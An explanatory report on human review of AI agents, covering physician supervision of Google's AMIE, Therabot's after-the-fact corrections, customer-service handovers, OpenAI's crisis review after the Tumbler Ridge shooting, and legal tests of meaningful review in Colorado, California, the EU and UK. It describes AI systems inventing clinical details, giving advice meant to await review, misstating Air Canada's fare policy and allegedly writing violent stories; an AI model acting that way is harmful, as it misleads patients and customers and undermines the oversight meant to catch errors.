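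One of seven board-certified internal medicine physicians watched each chat in real time, on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician kept their own camera and microphone off. They had instructions to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

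No physician had to stop a chat. Supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions during or at the end of a chat, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. After every chat, the supervisor held a debrief on the same call to answer questions and correct errors. A supervisor who sees the same screen as the patient can't take back a bad reply, but can use the debrief to correct it within minutes, probably before the patient has acted on it.

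Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, so a service with 1,000 such chats a day might need to stop as many as 30. The hospital switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 chats because the first had become slow, so the upper limit for each model alone is about 6%.

The patients were also fairly low-risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two of the 114 people who started a chat still wanted to discuss one of those excluded subjects, though they had booked their appointments for something else. A chatbot open to the public would get many more such patients. AMIE never had to send anyone to emergency care, so the study can't show whether it would have done so in time.

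The patients knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give worse answers.

The result also depends on what share of dangerous replies the supervisors would notice. The study didn't measure this, because nobody planted errors in the chats. If supervisors noticed only half of the dangerous replies, the upper limit would be 6% instead of 3%. A wrong diagnosis alone wasn't enough to justify a stop. AMIE's top-ranked diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, and its full list included the final one in 90%.

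Patients then saw a doctor, who could correct a wrong guess. But in 16 of the 60 surveys the doctors completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary first. A plan that relies on a second reviewer should allow for cases where that person hasn't read the agent's output.

The study suggests that, with screened patients and a physician present, AMIE rarely or never wrote anything the physician thought dangerous enough to interrupt. This is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that AMIE is safe. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that the study can't show whether AMIE improved care because it had no comparison group.

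Live supervision also saves no physician time, because a physician has to be present for the whole of every chat and then for the debrief. The video call required patients to have a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of trouble with their devices. An organisation might accept these drawbacks for its first few hundred patients, while it learns what goes wrong, but probably not after a hundred thousand.

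### Holding back only the advice

In Google's earlier study with patient actors, the agent's diagnosis and advice were held until a physician had reviewed them, so no physician had to be present during the chat. Vedadi and colleagues ran 60 scenarios and recruited 20 overseeing physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, all of whom had supervised colleagues. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and also held back their advice. The overseeing physicians didn't know who or what had done each interview.

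Overseeing the agent took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in a previous study. If a consultation lasts 20 minutes, a physician who only reviews would need 12 minutes and could handle five patients an hour instead of three.

The physicians' edits were less impressive. They failed to improve the quality of the agent's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. In other words, the edits made the diagnosis better in four scenarios, worse in 13, and neither in 43. The same physicians had more success with the human clinicians' work:

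| Who did the interview | First diagnosis correct, by automated rating | Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20.0% |

As with any override, when the draft is better, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and is more likely to change something that was already right. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, in which a draft that is unusually good partly by luck tends to get worse regardless of what the reviewer does.

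The physicians thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically important changes. Independent physicians thought the reviewers had not edited the agent's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. The reviewers had twelve years of practice and experience supervising people, which evidently isn't enough to make someone good at editing an AI's diagnosis.

The physicians consistently corrected details that the agent had made up. Their edits tended to improve its follow-up recommendations, although they made its choice of tests worse. A hospital could therefore ask reviewers to check the facts against the transcript, check the follow-up plan and the advice on when to seek urgent help, and change the diagnosis only if they can point to something in the conversation that the agent overlooked.

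Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google, list several reasons why the study may underrate reviewers. The physicians had no training in the task and could not ask the patient quick questions. Some edited with billing or other doctors in mind, which the raters may not have valued, and rating scales designed for human notes may not suit an AI's longer ones. The patients were actors in invented cases, and all communication was by text. They expect trained physicians in a familiar workflow to do better, which is plausible but untested.

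The design has weaknesses that training wouldn't remove. A reviewer working only from the transcript can't know the answer to a question the agent never asked. The agent covered about 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every symptom, but if the agent skipped an important question, the physician has to notice and call the patient back.

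The agent can also give advice that it is supposed to hold for a physician's review. Raters judged 90% of the agent's interviews to be free of individual medical advice, and none of the rest definitely contained any, though experts often disagree about what counts. In one borderline case, the agent told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Finally, some patients need advice too urgently to wait for review. An agent should tell a patient who reports crushing chest pain to call an ambulance immediately.

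### Correcting replies after they are sent

A therapy chatbot can't easily hold its replies for human review, because the replies are the treatment. Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed, therefore replies at once. Brodeur and colleagues write that staff checked all of its responses afterwards and contacted patients after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern. Vedadi and colleagues add that a conversation could reach a human clinician within minutes.

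Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Their 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and 106 were assigned to use the chatbot for four weeks. Staff had to step in 15 times over a participant's safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

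That is about one intervention for every four users, although one person may account for several. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need more than 900 interventions a day. Comparing this rate with AMIE's zero stops is little help in judging which agent is safer, because Therabot's users talked to it for weeks about the subjects that the Beth Israel study excluded, and its staff could step in over matters that wouldn't have justified interrupting a chat.

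Someone who responds to suicidal thoughts needs clinical training and has to know which services can reach the person, while someone who corrects a reply needs to know what the chatbot is allowed to advise on and what it tends to get wrong. Staff made the 13 corrections after participants had read the replies, and the count excludes any wrong replies that they missed.

Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health company Alan, uses a stricter version of this design. A physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the physician reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The 15-minute deadline suits Mo because Alan excludes high-risk conversations. It is soon enough to correct advice about a mild rash, but not advice about whether a severe allergic reaction can wait.

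These cases suggest dividing a conversation by how quickly a mistake could do harm. The agent can ask questions without review, advice that can wait can go to a reviewer for approval first, and staff can check the remaining replies soon after they are sent. If a wrong reply on a subject could do serious harm within minutes and the agent hasn't proved reliable on that subject, a person should handle it.

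### Handing a customer to a person

Companies rarely pay anyone to watch an AI agent's conversations with customers. An employee joins only after a handover, which is the customer-service form of escalation.

Five triggers for handing a conversation to a person cover most of what a company needs: the customer asks for a person; the agent has failed twice at the same request; the request exceeds the agent's authority, such as a refund above a set amount; the subject is on a list, which might include bereavement, fraud and threats of legal action; or the customer seems distressed. The first trigger works only if customers can find the option to ask for a person.

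Customers should also hear early in the conversation that a human employee is available. Huang and Dootson (2022), in *Chatbots and service failure*, asked people to imagine that a chatbot had failed to help them. Telling them late rather than early that an employee was available could make them more inclined to behave aggressively. People may not react to imagined scenarios as they would in real life, but telling customers early takes little effort.

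The employee who takes over needs the transcript and needs to know what the customer wants, what the agent has already checked, tried and promised, and why it handed the case over. An employee who doesn't know that the agent promised a refund may tell the customer there isn't one. A short summary above the transcript saves time, but each point should link to the passage it came from so that the employee can check it. The company also has to decide what happens if no employee picks up.

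A handover can also improve later answers. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India. If it can't answer a question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer, and that answer helps expand the chatbot's knowledge base. A company could do the same with the answers its employees give after a handover.

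Companies like to count how few conversations reach an employee, but a low count doesn't always mean good service. *Generative AI at Work* studied more than 5,000 customer support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI. When workers had the AI's help, customers treated them better and asked for a manager less often, so fewer escalations went with better service. When an agent works alone, fewer handovers may just mean that customers gave up. If an agent has 1,000 conversations and hands over 100, and 150 of the other customers phone within a week about the same problem, its success rate is 90% counting only the handovers, but 75% counting the calls as well.

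Neither study tested whether passing on the context improves the result. The advice is sensible, but a company that wants to know how much it helps would have to compare handovers with and without a summary.

A company may be held responsible for a chatbot's reply even if nobody reviewed it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

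British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against Air Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

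A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the case shows how review can fail even after someone finds the error. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could correct the chatbot. That might have helped later customers, but Moffatt got nothing until the tribunal ruled.

### Who reads a conversation about a crisis

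Conversations about suicide or violence are the hardest to hand over to a person, because the agent often has no clinic or call centre to send them to. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles them in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review them alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or send it for a more detailed review. A few cases get a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria.

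OpenAI trains these reviewers in its policies and procedures, limits their access to users' information and requires confidentiality. It doesn't claim that they are clinicians. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but only those that the first reviewer recognises as difficult.

Who hears about a crisis depends on who is in danger:

| Concern | Who may be told | Condition |
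|---|---|---|
| A user may harm others | Police | An imminent and credible risk |
| A teenager is in acute distress | Parents who have linked their account | Rare cases, after human review, without access to the chat |
| An adult may need support | A trusted contact whom the user has chosen | Human review before every notification |

According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs users who may harm themselves to a helpline, and OpenAI doesn't automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

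OpenAI aims to complete the human review for notifications to trusted contacts in under an hour. That is fast for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but an hour is a long time in a suicidal crisis. The chatbot's replies in the meantime may matter more than the review. CADE Project reports that the company has admitted its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

Some US states have started to regulate how chatbots handle crises. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing relationships with users, to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service. This referral can be fully automatic, so an operator could comply without anyone reading the conversation. Colorado's HB 26-1263 also deals with chatbots' crisis protocols.

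### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then six people at a school, five of them children aged 12 or 13. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's reviewers had read the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the ChatGPT account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooter and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported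 that the company had considered a referral. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed the company got in touch after the shooting.

The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. A ban is an odd response to somebody who may be dangerous, because it stops the chatbot from helping, at least for a while, but also ends the conversation in which reviewers could have seen the danger grow.

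Others dispute the company's account of how it reached its decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. The allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. A complaint reported in December refers to two rejected recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its reviewers found no planning that met the threshold.

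If OpenAI's version is correct, its reviewers applied a rule that was too strict. If the lawsuits' version is correct, the people who read the conversations recognised the danger but had no power to call the police, so on that decision they were advisers rather than reviewers. Better training in spotting violent intent would have solved neither problem, since the automated system and the reviewers had both noticed the account.

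Outsiders have had difficulty checking the reviewers' work. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A 90-page lawsuit has since made some of the conversations public (Global News, 2026, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*). If ChatGPT did write violent stories for the shooter, as alleged, the reviewers had to distinguish violent fiction from preparation for violence, which is hard to do from text alone.

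OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it will contact the police. O'Leary wrote that some changes had begun months before the letter, and that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Altman apologised in April, and British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

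In October, OpenAI announced further limits on what ChatGPT tells users about weapons and past mass attacks. It is also working on automated ways to intervene earlier, including ending conversations that fixate on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Ending a conversation takes effect immediately and needs no reviewer. But like a ban, it may cut off someone the chatbot could have calmed or steered towards help.

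### Earlier reporting against privacy

One argument for reporting earlier is that the people at risk can't ask for a review. Someone whom a user is planning to attack doesn't know that the conversation exists, and the company may be the only one that does. If the company doesn't report it, people may die, whereas an unnecessary report usually does far less harm. Two members of the US Congress, Foushee and Thompson, cited Tumbler Ridge in a letter urging AI companies to act at once on the dangers of their systems. OpenAI has also admitted that it would now refer the account, which suggests that the old threshold was too high.

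The case against rests partly on how many harmless people would be reported. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attempt a serious attack. With a strict threshold, reviewers might report three of the ten and 0.4% of the harmless users, or about 40 people. With a looser threshold and the same skill, they might report seven of the ten and 5% of the harmless users, or about 500 people. They would identify four more attackers and report about 460 more harmless people, or 115 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting, but the police may not be able to prevent an attack even when warned, and a report may send armed officers to the home of a novelist or a teenager who was venting.

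A referral also bypasses a legal safeguard. Police who want the content of a user's chats normally need legal process such as a search warrant. In an emergency they can ask without it, and in the second half of 2025 OpenAI received ten such requests and disclosed data in one case. When OpenAI makes a referral, it can show police a private conversation before any judge has considered the grounds. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it would have directed to a helpline. OpenAI seems to accept this argument for self-harm but not for threats to others, which is reasonable because a person who threatens others puts more than their own safety at risk.

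OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny notes that it gave no breakdown. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether it made too many referrals or too few.

A company has other options besides staying silent and calling the police. A second reviewer with clinical training could read every case in which the first recommends a referral. If a user has named a trusted contact, that person might be able to help before the police need to. And if the company decides against a referral, it could review the case again after a few weeks, including any new accounts, instead of closing it with a ban. Each of these steps intrudes on users' privacy because more people read their private conversations, though it intrudes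 less than a police visit.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Two especially useful figures to include would be how many referrals the police judged credible and how often managers overruled a reviewer who wanted to make a referral.

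## Records, responsibility and the legal tests of real review

Who is responsible for a wrong decision depends partly on when a person reviewed it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a lender's agent wrongly refuses a loan. If an underwriter approved the refusal before the letter went out, the underwriter answers for it and should be able to explain it. If the refusal took effect at once and an auditor read a sample of refusals the following week, the auditor didn't decide the case and may never have seen it. The auditor answers for the process, including whether the sample was large enough to reveal common faults. If the applicant appeals, the appeal reviewer can correct a decision someone else made. A reviewer who upholds the wrong refusal isn't to blame for the original error, but has repeated it with more information available.

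Switching from approval to batch review shifts responsibility from the people who read files to the managers who decide how many files to read. If a lender reviews 5% of refusals, whoever chose that percentage has accepted any errors in the 95% that nobody reads. The lender's policy should name that person.

The organisation has to answer to the applicant, whoever reviewed the case. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though no employee had checked the reply. Inside the organisation, though, blame often falls on the last person who handled the case.

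### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over what happened. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the system and the company behind it.

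One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was closed and made the accident worse. Many people blamed the operators, although the panel was misleading.

A reviewer can be in the same position. Suppose an employer expects a recruiter to check 400 of an agent's rejections in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The agent's summary omits a covering letter that explains a career gap, and the recruiter approves the rejection. Formally, a qualified person with full authority made the decision, but whoever set the target of 400 made it very unlikely that the recruiter would find the letter.

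The usual reply is that a named person still has to approve important decisions. Otherwise, the supplier can blame the employer's settings, the employer can blame the supplier's model, and the applicant has nobody to ask for an explanation. A named approver also has a reason to refuse to sign. But accountability alone may not make people more careful. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were told they were responsible checked no more thoroughly.

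Sometimes the person overseeing the machine is partly at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

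The two positions are compatible if a named reviewer is responsible only for what they could see, had time to check and had the power to change. The managers who set the caseload and chose what appears on the reviewer's screen should be responsible for the rest. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions set much the same conditions for a human review to count as real.

### What Colorado presumes

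Colorado's SB 26-189 covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect.

The law calls the tools it regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. Its main duties apply only when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer could try to avoid those duties by arguing that a recruiter made every decision and the score was only background information.

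The state attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that make this argument harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

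- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. The manager can probably rebut this presumption, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

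The requirement for enough time is the most useful addition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had offered two versions of the test in August, neither of which mentioned time. A recruiter who reviews 300 ranked applications in three hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each. That recruiter may have the authority and expertise to disagree with the ranking, but would struggle to show that they had time to reach their own view.

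One of the August versions would have accepted as evidence a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before the tool's output was available. The department chose the other version, but such a record would still help to show that the review was independent. That alone would make it worth keeping, even though the evidence is mixed on whether recording a judgement first improves decisions.

The presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the employer rebuts it, the law doesn't require the employer to explain a rejection or offer the applicant a human review. Colorado therefore gives organisations a choice between real review before the decision and the chance of an appeal afterwards. But if a careless review is well documented, the employer may still rebut the presumption, leaving a rejected applicant with neither.

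The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general can't enforce it yet. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the earlier law. A court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. In early December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must first give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation if the office thinks it can be corrected. It may be years before a court decides what counts as enough time or expertise.

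### When an applicant asks for a person

If a covered tool influenced a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. An applicant who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days from receiving it to finish the review.

An applicant who hears on day 30 and appeals immediately could therefore wait until day 75 for an answer, by which time an employer may have filled the post. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required organisations to suspend the outcome during the review where possible. This would let a tenant whose landlord had decided not to renew a lease stay during the review. It would do less for somebody refused a job or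 loan, because suspending the refusal would not give them the job or loan.

The August draft also sets requirements for the appeal reviewer, but the department revised it before adoption, so organisations should check each requirement against the final text. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The more serious the decision, the more the reviewer needs to know about the subject. The reviewer also needs training in what the tool considered, and enough knowledge to tell whether further evidence would be worth reading. Senior managers must not steer the outcome or retaliate against the reviewer.

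The reviewer's task can vary widely from case to case. In one example in the draft, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its tool counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Checking that the tool worked correctly would not reveal the mistake, because the tool was never given the results of the investigation, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

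In the other example, a shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. This review would find a software fault but miss an unreasonable cut-off or a score based on somebody else's debts. A customer who suspects the data is wrong would first need to have it corrected, which they have a separate legal right to request.

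The right to human review also applies only where review is "commercially reasonable". Under the draft, this depends on factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the organisation. The organisation must prove that a review would be unreasonable. If somebody has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

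Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in the appeal review. This protects the applicant from a second system that misses the same things as the first, and keeps the reviewer from seeing a new recommendation before reading the file. It also makes reviews slower, because a person may have to read a year of bank statements without software to sort them.

The ban may also be narrower than it sounds. The August draft applied it to "ADMT", and the law's text, published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. An employer might argue that the ban doesn't cover an AI summary of the appeal file because the summary isn't ADMT. A summary can leave out the decisive document, so appeal reviewers should read the originals whether or not the law requires it.

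The draft also treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the decision, but not that they used it well. A reviewer who tossed a coin over each refusal would reverse about half of them, and each reversal would count as a sign of meaningful review.

### Objections from business and from privacy groups

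The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected to the October draft, which presumed influence only if the decision was consistent with the tool's output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. The Chamber argued that this would penalize accuracy and discourage companies from paying for human review.

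Agreement in a single case is almost no evidence that the agent influenced the reviewer. In the earlier example, the agent is right 97% of the time and the reviewer 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 876 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, even if the reviewer never sees the agent's answer.

But a presumption also determines who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the recruiter opened the CV, but the employer can. If applicants had to prove that the score mattered, almost none would succeed. A careful employer can easily keep the necessary record, so the rule only prevents it from claiming a review that never happened.

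In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, consistency is no longer part of the presumption, and disagreement with the tool is instead evidence for the employer. This meets the Chamber's objection in form but broadens the presumption, because any score the decision-maker saw can now trigger it.

In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the law should consider whether a person has the practical ability and authority to override a tool, not how often they do. A low override rate does prove little, since a good agent needs few overrides. But authority is also weak evidence of real review, since the recruiter who moved an agent's choices forward "almost blindly" had full authority to reject them.

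The Chamber also considers the rules on appeal reviewers stricter than the law, which it says requires only a trained person with the authority to override. It asked for at least 12 months to comply. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that its members might have two months or less to recruit and train qualified reviewers and set up the necessary records. AFSA's complaint about the timetable is fair, because a lender that rushes to appoint reviewers will probably choose them by job title and have no time to test which errors they catch.

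Privacy advocates think the rules are too weak. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the October draft a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the rules would allow organisations to "continue to avoid responsibility".

This concern is partly valid even under the adopted rules. The evidence that rebuts the presumption comes from the organisation's own files, and an applicant who never receives an explanation has no occasion to challenge that evidence. An employer could require recruiters to tick a box confirming that they read each CV, then treat the ticks as proof that the law doesn't apply. Whether that works will depend on how closely the attorney general examines such records.

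### How other laws define a real review

Other laws also set tests for whether a person was really involved, but they differ on what that person must know and when the review must happen.

| Law | Applies from | What the reviewer must know | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colorado, SB 26-189** | January 2027, with enforcement suspended | The subject of the decision | Before the decision, to rebut the presumption; within 45 days of a request for appeal review |
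| **California, privacy regulations** | January 2027 | How to interpret and use the output | Before the decision, to stay outside the rules; otherwise an opt-out or a human appeal |
| **EU, AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | December 2027 for hiring and credit scoring | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | While the system is in use, but not necessarily before each decision |
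| **EU, GDPR, Article 22** | May 2018 | Enough to judge the case and change the decision | Before the decision, to stay outside the article; afterwards at the person's request |
| **UK, data protection law** | February 2026 in its current form | Enough to weigh up the output and depart from it | Before anyone applies the result; afterwards at the person's request |

California's rules apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know what the tool's output means and how to use it, must examine that output together with whatever else bears on the case, and must have the power to settle or alter the outcome in light of what they find. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules don't apply to the tool.

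Colorado emphasises knowledge of the subject, while California emphasises knowledge of the system. An experienced underwriter who doesn't know what a risk score of 82 means could meet Colorado's requirement for expertise but fail California's. Someone who understands the score but can't read a sole trader's accounts might meet California's requirement but fail Colorado's. A good reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge, and a company that operates in both states also has a legal reason to train for both.

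California's rules don't list sufficient time as a separate condition, though a reviewer with 36 seconds could do hardly any analysis. When a covered tool makes the decision without human involvement, the business must generally let people opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards. Exceptions include some tools that only assess whether an applicant can do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

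The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems however good the reviewers are. These systems include most of those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

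Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. An employer could try to comply with well-designed batch review, if that suits the risks. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they agreed to move the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

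Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the affected person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

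Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if a person simply approves everything. The guidance requires meaningful oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

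The SCHUFA ruling, also from 2023, extends to the step before the human decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of her score, because the bank couldn't give one and SCHUFA wouldn't have been required to.

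If a hiring agent invites 200 of 2,000 applicants to interview and nobody looks at the other 1,800 applications, then by this reasoning the agent alone made those 1,800 rejections, even if people interviewed the 200 carefully.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. The new law permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention, and it defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Under the regulator's established guidance, a reviewer must weigh up and interpret the result before applying it to the person, and should consider other relevant factors. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to go against the system. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. In its 2026 work on recruitment,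 the regulator draws attention to employers that regard a tool as only supporting their recruiters, even though nobody meaningfully reviews the applicants it screens out.

None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch. Their tests cover the conditions for a good review, such as the reviewer's authority, knowledge and access to evidence. This is understandable because a regulator can check these conditions more easily than performance, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss most errors.

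### 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each

Records can sometimes show that a review didn't happen. In 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures Cigna would cover for it. When the two didn't match, a doctor signed the denial. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 at a time took about ten seconds.

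According to company documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim.

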